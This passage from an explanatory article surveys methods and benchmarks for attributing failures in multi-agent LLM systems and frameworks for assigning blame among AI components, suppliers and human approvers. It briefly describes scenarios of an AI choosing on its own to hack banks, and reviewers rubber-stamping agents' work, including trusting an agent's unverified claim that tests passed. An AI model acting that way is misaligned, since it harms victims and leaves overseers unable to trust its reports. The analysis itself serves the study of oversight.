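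These scores come from tests in which CHIEF was given the correct answer to the original question. Without that answer, step accuracy fell to 45.60% on the short logs and stayed at 29.31% on the long ones. An engineer testing a system on known questions will have the answers, but a firm investigating a customer's complaint may not.

### Models trained to find errors

Another approach is to train a model specifically for attribution. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), AgenTracer's developers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on about 2,500 failed runs labelled with the decisive step. To get those labels, they replayed runs with one step changed and inserted faults into others. The model reads a log once and gives a step with its reasoning, so it takes little compute to use, but it may do worse on systems unlike those in its training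 data. GraphTracer is a similar model whose training examples draw on graphs of how information passed between steps.

Wang and colleagues list AgenTracer's step accuracy as 42.90% on the short logs and 20.70% on the long ones, and GraphTracer's as 49.97% and 28.63%. CHIEF scores higher than both methods on both sets of logs, but it beats GraphTracer by less than one point on the long ones. They also list FAMAS, which runs a failed task many times and looks for statistical differences between the runs. FAMAS identified the responsible step in 41.38% of the long logs, well ahead of CHIEF, but used nearly eight times as much text per log.

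These scores lack independent confirmation. Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce AgenTracer, GraphTracer, FAMAS and a fourth method, ECHO, but could not match the published results. None of the four had released code that would run. Some later comparisons copy the published figures. For example, *FALAT* (2026) reruns CHIEF but takes AgenTracer's results from earlier work.

### The best scores in October 2026

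If we average over both subsets, with and without the correct answers, as Zhang and colleagues did, CHIEF names the right agent in 73.9% of cases and the right step in 39.1%. The original figures from 2025 were 53.5% and 14.2%.

A newer system finds more of the responsible steps. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports identifying the correct agent in 72.3% of all 184 logs and the correct step in 52.7%, using the model GLM-5.2. The system draws a graph of which steps used which earlier content, marks suspicious steps, and traces where each error came from and what it affected. In one log, a web-browsing agent retrieved a table of films at step 12. An assistant overlooked one film when it compared two rankings at step 16, and the total given at step 19 was wrong. Because the table had contained the missing film, DeFA identified step 16 as the source of the error, which matched the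 human label.

The DeFA figures weight every log equally, and DeFA takes only the task and the log as input. With the same weighting and without the correct answers, CHIEF scores 69.9% for the agent and 40.5% for the step. The two systems used different language models, so the gap between their scores doesn't measure the methods alone.

Better models account for part of the progress since 2025. Deng and colleagues reran the three original judging methods with three newer models. Binary search with Qwen3.8-Max found 37.5% of the responsible steps. With GPT-4o, it had found 18.6% when given the correct answer and 13.5% without it. Reading the whole log at once improved much less, finding fewer than 18% of the steps with any of the newer models.

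*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) claims the best step accuracy on each subset, with gains over the previous best of 4.40 points on the short logs and 3.45 points on the long ones. Its method, EMFA, traces how errors spread and looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress.

The gain on the long logs is two logs out of 58. CHIEF's 29.31% is 17 of those logs, and with a sample that small, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 19% to 42%, a range that includes FAMAS's 41.38%. There are therefore too few long logs to reliably rank methods whose scores differ by a few points, although the results do show that the best methods have improved on those of 2025.

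### Imagined corrections and real ones

Most of these methods use counterfactual reasoning without running the counterfactual. Abduct-Act-Predict has a model imagine the next few turns, CHIEF checks whether an upstream mistake would explain a later one, and EMFA checks whether a small repair would prevent the failure. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that EMFA relies on a model's assessment instead of a replay, and note that this matches how the experts labelled Who&When.

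A high score therefore means that the model's guesses agree with the experts' guesses. If a replay showed that a labelled correction would not have saved the run, a method that used this evidence would be marked wrong even though it was correct. A judge's guess is also least reliable when the correction leads to something the log doesn't contain, such as a different web page, because the judge has to invent it.

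Chen and colleagues tested a method that reruns part of the system. A model first proposes up to three suspect steps and what each should have produced. The method then replays the run to a suspect step, changes the agent's input to steer it away from the mistake, and monitors the next three steps. With the correct answers available, this raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% and agent accuracy from 65.9% to 66.7%.

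Even this replay stops before the task ends, so it doesn't apply either definition of the decisive step. Chen and colleagues chose a short window because many tasks would fail anyway because of flaws in the system's design, and because chance has more influence the longer a run continues. The method can show that the agents behave better after a correction, but not that the task would have succeeded.

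Ma and colleagues took 50 failed runs, had GPT-4o write a repair based on their method's diagnosis, and reran each task from the repaired step. The reruns succeeded 37.8% of the time, compared with 18.3% after a random change and 15.4% with no repair. The unrepaired reruns that succeeded presumably did so by luck, since all 50 runs had originally failed. The diagnoses were clearly useful, but a successful repair doesn't prove that the method found the earliest decisive step. In the claims office, correcting the checker prevents a wrong payment even when the error began with reader A. The random change was also a weak control. A better one would have had GPT-4o repair a randomly chosen step with equal care.

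### What the full record adds

The logs in Who&When show what each agent produced but not what it received. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which a web-browsing agent did not apply a requirement that a place be within a five-minute walk. The orchestrator, which directs the other agents, had noted the requirement two steps earlier. The log does not show whether the orchestrator failed to pass it on or the browsing agent disregarded it. A record of the browsing agent's exact input would show which happened.

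Chen and colleagues estimate that developers couldn't reliably identify the responsible step from outputs alone in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, or about 39 logs. To address this, they built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, a single-agent system that edits software. A program between each system and its language model recorded every request and response, including the prompts and the history the agent could see. The benchmark also stores each system's configuration and design.

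They tested the value of this information with GPT-4o as the judge, giving it tools to look up the details of any step.

| Information available to the judge | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No system configuration or design | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The full record improved step accuracy by 13 percentage points, and replay added 3. For a firm that wants to diagnose failures, recording the inputs is therefore a better first investment than building a system for reruns. But even with the full record, most of the decisive steps were not identified.

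The ranking of the simple methods also changed. With the full record and the correct answers, the model found 28.1% of the steps when it read everything at once and 16.7% when it went step by step. Chen and colleagues suggest that the longer inputs were more than the model could use effectively. The best method for short output logs may therefore not be the best for complete records.

Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One. The judge identified 8% of the decisive steps in the first third of a run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. A bad plan may cause no visible trouble until much later, while a failed search near the end is obvious. A tool with this weakness will tend to miss planning mistakes.

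### Errors inserted on purpose

*ReCast* (2026) reports that the developers of Who&When Pro created its labels by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the task then failed. The benchmark has 12,326 such runs, enough to measure small differences between methods. The labels are also better evidence of causation than an expert's reading, because the developers made the change and observed the outcome. A single failure could still be bad luck, so the strongest version of this test would also rerun the task from the same point without the error.

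Scores on Who&When Pro are much higher than on Who&When. On 300 text runs from Who&When Pro, Deng and colleagues found the correct step 80.3% of the time with GLM-5.2. The same model found it 69.7% of the time by reading the whole log at once, a method that found only 17.9% on Who&When. Some runs in Who&When Pro accept more than one answer, which raises scores, and inserted errors may stand out more than those agents make naturally. Some labels in Who&When may also be wrong or impossible to infer from the outputs. Only this last explanation would mean that the tools work better on real failures than their Who&When scores suggest.

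Inserted errors can also leave clues unrelated to the failure. *BLADE* (2026) removes data from the benchmark's construction that would reveal where the errors are. It also includes failures that arose naturally, which helps check whether a method has only learned to recognise inserted errors.

### When more than one step is to blame

Who&When and TraceElephant label each run with a single culprit. In the bad run, where the two readers' errors are together a cause of the failure, a judge that found both would have to name just one. If the other reader was the labelled culprit, the judge would score zero on that run, the same as a judge that blamed an agent with no part in the failure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that CHIEF looks for a single decisive cause and that they haven't tested it on failures that build up from many small deviations.

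Choosing one culprit also makes the labels less consistent. The formal definition in Who&When selects the earliest decisive mistake, but Zhang and colleagues also say the experts selected the most severe ones, and acknowledge that severity can be subjective. An expert could correctly label either an early misreading or a later, more obvious blunder, depending on which instruction they followed.

Who&When Pro sometimes accepts several answers, which solves part of this problem. It would help more if the benchmark distinguished steps that were each decisive alone from steps that an engineer would have to correct together. In the claims office, the engineer would then know whether repairing one reader was enough. Without such labels, she can test the named step first by correcting it, rerunning the task several times, and comparing the results with reruns in which she changed nothing. If the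 correction makes no difference, she can then correct that step together with another suspected step, in case the two jointly caused the failure.

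## Causing an outcome and answering for it

The human approver in the claims office has the highest possible degree of responsibility for the wrong payment in the bad run, because refusing to sign would have stopped it. But the approver signed only because the checker had found nothing wrong. Whether they should answer for the payment also depends on what they knew or should have known, whether they had a real alternative, what they would have had to give up to take it, and whether checking the proposal was their duty.

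### Knowledge, alternatives and cost

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, combine the first three in one score. They compare the action a that someone took with an alternative a′, using probabilities from before the action:

δ = P(bad outcome if a) − P(bad outcome if a′), or 0 if the difference is negative

blameworthiness relative to a′ = δ × (N − extra cost of a′) / N

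Cost can include time, effort, distress and danger. The extra cost is 0 if a′ costs no more than a. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and a larger N makes cost matter less. A person's blameworthiness is the highest score across all the alternatives. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ is 1, but the cost can bring Bob's blameworthiness for Tom's death close to 0.

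If the checker never rejects a right proposal, it passes 810 right proposals and 38 wrong ones in a thousand claims. A proposal that reaches the approver with a clean verdict is therefore wrong with probability 38/848, or about 0.045. Suppose reading the proposal would take 20 minutes and reveal half of these errors, and N is 60 minutes. Then δ is about 0.022, and the approver's blameworthiness for not reading is two thirds of that, or 0.015. Refusing to sign would prevent every wrong payment but leave valid claims unpaid. If the office considers leaving them unpaid as bad as losing more than 40 minutes, refusing doesn't raise the score.

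The approver's degree of responsibility is 1, based on the effect their signature had in this run, but their blameworthiness is 0.015, based on the effect they could have expected it to have.

An approver who believed the checker was perfect would score 0 if the score were calculated from their own beliefs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore allow it to be calculated from the probabilities the person ought to have used. For example, a doctor who never read a drug's published warnings can't excuse a patient's death by honestly believing the drug was safe. If the office had told the approver that the checker misses one error in five, the approver should have used that figure.

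The blameworthiness score applies to one outcome at a time. Suppose six people will die if nobody pulls a lever. Pulling it would cut one person's risk of death to 0.2 but wouldn't help the other five. Someone who does nothing scores 0 for the five deaths and, if pulling the lever has no drawbacks, 0.8 for the sixth. Intention is separate from blameworthiness. Roughly, a person intends an outcome if they would not have acted had the action been unable to affect it. An approver who signs to clear the queue would still sign if signing couldn't affect the payment, so they don't intend the wrong payment.

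### Duty

Suppose a colleague could also have spent 20 minutes reading the claim and stopped the payment. The formula gives the colleague and the approver the same score because their δ and cost are the same, even though only the approver had the job of checking the claim.

A duty is an obligation attached to a role by a contract, a law or a job description. It is not a causal effect, so rerunning the office cannot reveal it. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, acknowledge that courts may consider how far someone departed from a legal norm, a factor their definitions leave out. To account for duties, an office could first decide who had a duty to prevent an error, then score only those people. It would have to write the duties down before anything went wrong, because otherwise each party could describe its role narrowly afterwards.

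### Blame for a group

Friedenberg and Halpern want to fix a problem with the individual blameworthiness score, which can be close to 0 for every member of a group that could have prevented the outcome. In their example, a hundred fishermen share a lake, and all the fish will die if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so he does too, and the fish die. Each fisherman's score is close to 0 because he correctly believed that his own choice would make almost no difference.

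Their solution is to score the group by comparing what happened with what it could have achieved by coordinating, taking into account how hard coordinating would have been. A group of fishermen gets a low score if they share no language, because coordinating would have been very hard, and a high score if they could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing. The Shapley value then divides the group's score among its members.

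In the main example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill, and five members vote no. One of the five thought that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes, and that a group of n members could raise everyone else's chance by 5n percentage points at a cost of 100n. Pressure from all seven would have raised the bill's chance of passing by 0.453, at a cost of 700. The published group score of 0.390 corresponds to N = 5,000, because 0.453 × (5,000 − 700)/5,000 = 0.390.

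| Committee member | Group's blameworthiness | Her own share |
|---|---|---|
| Voted no; changing her vote would have cost 2,000 | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Voted no; changing her vote would have cost 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Voted no, and thought pressure less effective (3n points) | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

The third member's share is higher than the first's even though her group's score is lower. Each member's own vote can matter more when persuasion works less well. Each row uses that member's own beliefs and costs, so the shares in the table aren't parts of a single total. A firm splitting a bill would have to use one set of beliefs for everyone.

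The philosopher David Cooper would reject dividing blame among a group's members. As Friedenberg and Halpern summarise him, blame can belong to a group the way flavour belongs to a stew, with no definite amount due to each ingredient.

In the claims office, the difficulty of coordinating suggests that whoever designed the office should answer for the outcome. If the two readers couldn't exchange messages, they couldn't have compared sums, but the designer could have connected them.

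### Rules for people who review an AI's decisions

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin measure how blameworthy it is to use an AI that flags doubtful cases for a person by comparing it with a reference policy in which the person decides every case.

For a single error, they ask whether the person would also have made it when deciding alone. If so, they call the error inevitable. Otherwise, they call it avoidable. Taken literally, their rules assign responsibility as follows.

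| | Inevitable error | Avoidable error |
|---|---|---|
| The AI flagged the case | The human | The AI and the designer of the flagging rule |
| The AI decided alone | The AI and the designer | The AI and the designer |

The test of the rules used a set of 5,863 chest X-rays, with a weak image classifier as the AI and a stronger one in place of the doctor. The system made 158 errors. Two were inevitable and flagged, 83 were inevitable and unflagged, and 73 were avoidable. The rules therefore hold the AI and the designer responsible for 156 errors. The simulated doctor would also have made more than half of those, so the result depends largely on the rule for unflagged inevitable errors.

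That rule makes some sense as a judgement of conduct, because the AI could not know when it decided alone whether the doctor would also be wrong. The doctor would have corrected 73 of the AI's 156 errors (47%) on the inevitable-unflagged and avoidable cases, so asking for help would often have worked.

But if the AI's fault is failing to ask for help, it is equally at fault when it guesses correctly, yet the rules cover only wrong outcomes. They also make no exception for an AI that had good reason to be confident. Suppose a person would correct half of an AI's errors, each error costs $400, and each review costs $5. Asking for help is then worthwhile only if the AI's chance of being wrong is above 2.5%. An AI with a true error rate of 1% on some type of case would be right not to ask, but the rules would still blame it for every error on those cases. A better rule would blame the AI's designer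 whenever the AI failed to flag a case above the threshold, whatever the outcome.

The cell for flagged, avoidable errors has a different problem. The person sees the AI's output as well as the case, so the output can mislead someone who would have been right alone. The claims office's approver may be such a person. Under the rules, they are not responsible if they could have found the error by reading the proposal, because it was avoidable, but they are responsible if they would have missed it however carefully they read, because it was inevitable. This is the wrong way round for a reviewer whose duty is to read. It is probably unintended, since the argument for blaming the AI for avoidable errors assumes that the AI didn't ask for help.

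### How people judge chains of humans and AI

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in the UK and US to judge stories in which bank accounts are hacked and money is lost. They recruited 50 people for their first study and about 160 for each of the other four. Participants rated how much each party caused the loss, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen it, on scales from 0 to 100. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without that party.

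The second study varied the AI's autonomy, and the third reversed the roles of the human and the AI.

| Story | Human as cause | AI as cause |
|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to make money by hacking banks | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| Human tells AI to make money; AI decides to hack | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| AI sets its own goal and decides to hack | 48.0 | 78.1 |
| AI tells human to make money by hacking banks | 83.1 | 56.6 |
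| AI tells human to make money; human decides to hack | 92.2 | Under 30 |

Participants saw the AI as the main cause once it chose the method, but letting it choose the goal too made no significant difference. They saw the human as the main cause both when the human ordered the AI to do the hacking and when the AI ordered the human to do it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think an AI is less free than a human to refuse orders.

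Participants did not assign blame by the but-for test. In the first story, they thought the loss would have been about as unlikely without the human as without the AI, but they rated the human's blame at 86.7 and the AI's at 47.4.

The fourth study added the AI's developer, who had either ignored a test showing that the system could attack banks or never run such tests. Participants rated the developer as a major cause despite its distance from the hacking, about equal to the user who ordered the hacking and the AI that chose to hack. Adding the developer hardly changed the AI's ratings but lowered the user's, mainly in the story where the user had only asked for money.

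The fifth study split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, the user's causality rating fell from 50.9 to 25.0, although participants did not have to divide a fixed total. Shapley shares also change when the analyst splits a component, but that change results from how the shares are calculated.

Comparisons between studies are less reliable than comparisons within a study, because each study recruited its own participants. The participants' average age, for example, was 37.6 in the second study and about 45 in the three later ones. All the stories concerned one kind of crime, and none included a person who approves an AI's work, so the results don't show how people would judge the claims office's approver.

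These findings can help predict how a jury or the public will react, since legal decisions about causation often draw on common sense, but they don't establish who is responsible. If people rate a human as more of a cause than an AI for the same act, they may be recognising a real difference in autonomy or showing a bias, and we can't find out which by collecting more ratings of the same kind. The drop in the user's rating is another reason for caution, because a defendant could benefit just by describing the AI as two components. Carro and Lagnado present their work as descriptive, not as a guide to what the law should be.

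### When approval stops being a check

At 20 minutes per proposal, the approver can read 24 in an eight-hour day. If the office sends them 240 that day, they have two minutes for each, which is too little time to find a reason to refuse, even though they still have the authority to do so.

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that beyond some volume of work, approval of this kind becomes a ritual. They define a responsibility vacuum as a case where a decision took effect but nobody had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. Their main example is software, where AI agents write code, automated tests check it and a person approves it. The argument also covers payments and other decisions that are costly to get wrong. It has five premises:

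1. AI agents can produce decisions faster than any fixed number of people can check them.
2. Each decision needs a person's formal approval.
3. Nobody is responsible for whole batches of decisions.
4. The organisation values speed over careful checking.
5. Authority attaches to each decision separately.

Once the ratio of incoming decisions to those a reviewer can properly check passes a threshold, the reviewer has too little time to understand each one and relies on substitutes, such as a report that all tests passed. Romanchuk and Bondar describe this as a sudden change of regime rather than a gradual loss of quality. The approval record doesn't show whether anyone read the code. After a failure, the reviewer points to the tests, but the only evidence that they were run may be an agent's claim.

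They also argue that adding automated checks makes matters worse. Reviewers with limited time turn to the evidence that takes the least effort to assess, so each new check draws their attention away from the code, and they gradually lose the habit of reading it.

Romanchuk and Bondar present no data and say they need none because their conclusion follows from the premises. That is fair for the simplest part, since nobody can do 20 minutes of work in two minutes. But their claims that there is a sudden threshold and that extra checks do harm are about how people behave. An office could test both by inserting known errors into proposals, varying the workload and the number of automated checks, and counting how many errors the approvers catch. If the catch rate fell steadily as the workload rose, there would be no sudden threshold. If extra checks left the rate unchanged or raised it, perhaps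 by freeing approvers to look for other kinds of error, the claim that they do harm would be wrong.

The first premise may also fail outside software. Agents can generate code almost without limit, but customers determine how many insurance claims arrive, so an office that receives 240 claims a day could hire ten approvers.

One approver could also remain a useful check on the office without reviewing every claim. Suppose they read 24 randomly chosen proposals a day that the checker has passed, and still catch half of the errors in them. They would have about a 93% chance of finding at least one error in a five-day week. That would show the office that its checker was missing errors, though it would not protect most individual customers.

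Romanchuk and Bondar propose three remedies: limiting the number of decisions, making someone responsible for a batch or for the whole system, or letting the system decide and holding the organisation liable. Sampling fits the second remedy.

The conclusion that responsibility becomes undefined is too strong. The manager who gave one person 240 claims had authority over the workload and could work out that it left two minutes for each. The blameworthiness formula applies to that staffing decision, where the alternative was to add nine approvers and the cost was their salaries. The approver could read one proposal properly only by neglecting about nine others. Unless the approver hid the problem or had promised to read everything, the manager has more to answer for.

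### Two ways to assign responsibility to parties

A court or a firm has to connect components to people and companies that can pay. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a graph for courts to use. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a calculation based on provenance, a record of how each component contributed to a result.

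The Operational Agency Graph has separate nodes for people, for legal entities such as companies, and for AI agents. The AI agents cannot be liable, so their nodes serve only to trace fault back to the people and companies behind them. The court examines three features of each agent:

- its pursuit of goals, as a stand-in for intent;
- its ability to predict consequences, as a stand-in for foresight;
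- its safety design, as a stand-in for reasonable care.

Each arrow has a direction, a description and a weight, such as heavy, moderate or light. If a supplier gave the claims office's checker a fragile safety filter when sturdier ones were available, the arrow from supplier to checker would be heavy. The weight expresses legal significance, not the size of an effect. Mukherjee and Chang's framework does not cover whether something was a cause in fact, so a court would still have to establish that separately. Two experts could also weight the same arrow differently, but the three features would at least show where they disagreed.

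Hu and colleagues start from causal contribution, which they define for a party p as

κ(p) = P(harm in this run) − P(harm if p's relevant decisions were removed or neutralised)

A party's responsibility is proportional to κ if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and 0 otherwise. Institutions such as regulators and standards bodies take the remaining responsibility, so that the total is 1. The "responsibility tensor" is a three-dimensional table indexed by party, harm and kind of responsibility, such as legal or moral. The weight given to each kind depends on the field's governance rules, and the parties can contest that weight.

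In the bad run, if different firms supply the two readers, neutralising either firm's mistake still leaves the payment wrong, so κ is 0 for both firms. If one firm supplied both readers, neutralising its decisions would correct both sums, and its κ would be 1. Suppliers could therefore avoid responsibility by dividing the work between them. Hu and colleagues include a rule that no party can escape responsibility for a foreseeable contribution, but it would not prevent this because it applies only when κ is above 0.

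The formula also does not determine the size of the shares. In the bad run, the checker's supplier and the office that employs the approver each have a κ of 1. If both could have foreseen the harm, they might take half each, or a quarter each with the remaining half left for institutions. Both divisions satisfy the proportionality rule.

Hu and colleagues tested a different part of their proposal. On four benchmarks, their monitors did better than chance at predicting, from the early part of a run, whether the task would fail. Such a warning could help someone stop a run in time, but it doesn't measure any party's contribution. In the paper's worked example, the monitor detected a pattern of badly aimed searches, and the researchers then used their own judgement to attribute the problem to the developer of the search skill.

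The graph is better suited to arguing about fault, while the provenance record is better suited to showing what happened. A court could use the record to test whether an arrow in the graph matches what happened. Both methods still need a definition of causation that can handle joint causes.

### What a claimant can prove

Liability for an injury normally requires proof that the defendant was a but-for cause of it, and Carro and Lagnado note that scholars and policymakers expect this to be hard to prove in AI supply chains. It is hard in the claims office because each reader's supplier can truthfully say that the payment would still have been wrong without its reader's mistake, and because the evidence that could show how the mistakes combined may be in another firm's logs.

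Responsibility is also harder to assign when an agent acts independently. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the agents, because the law does not recognise them as persons. The user can say that the request was lawful and general, and the developer can say that the product has many legitimate uses.

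A customer of the claims office may not need to work out each supplier's share of the responsibility. Where joint and several liability applies, a firm that has paid the customer in full must try to recover part of the money from the others. Friedenberg and Halpern expect blameworthiness to matter mainly when the firms divide the payment among themselves. They also cite Ferey and Dehez, who applied the Shapley value to cases where the damage from each party's act depended on earlier acts, and found that the results agreed with some past rulings.

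Presumptions could also ease the burden of proof. Hu and colleagues discuss the presumption of fault in the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, but the European Commission withdrew the 2022 proposal in 2025, so claimants can't rely on it.

The EU AI Act may help indirectly, because it requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The listed insurance uses are risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover, so an office that only handles claims for spoiled food would probably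 have no logging duty under these rules. Its customers would depend on whatever records the office and its suppliers had chosen, or agreed by contract, to keep.
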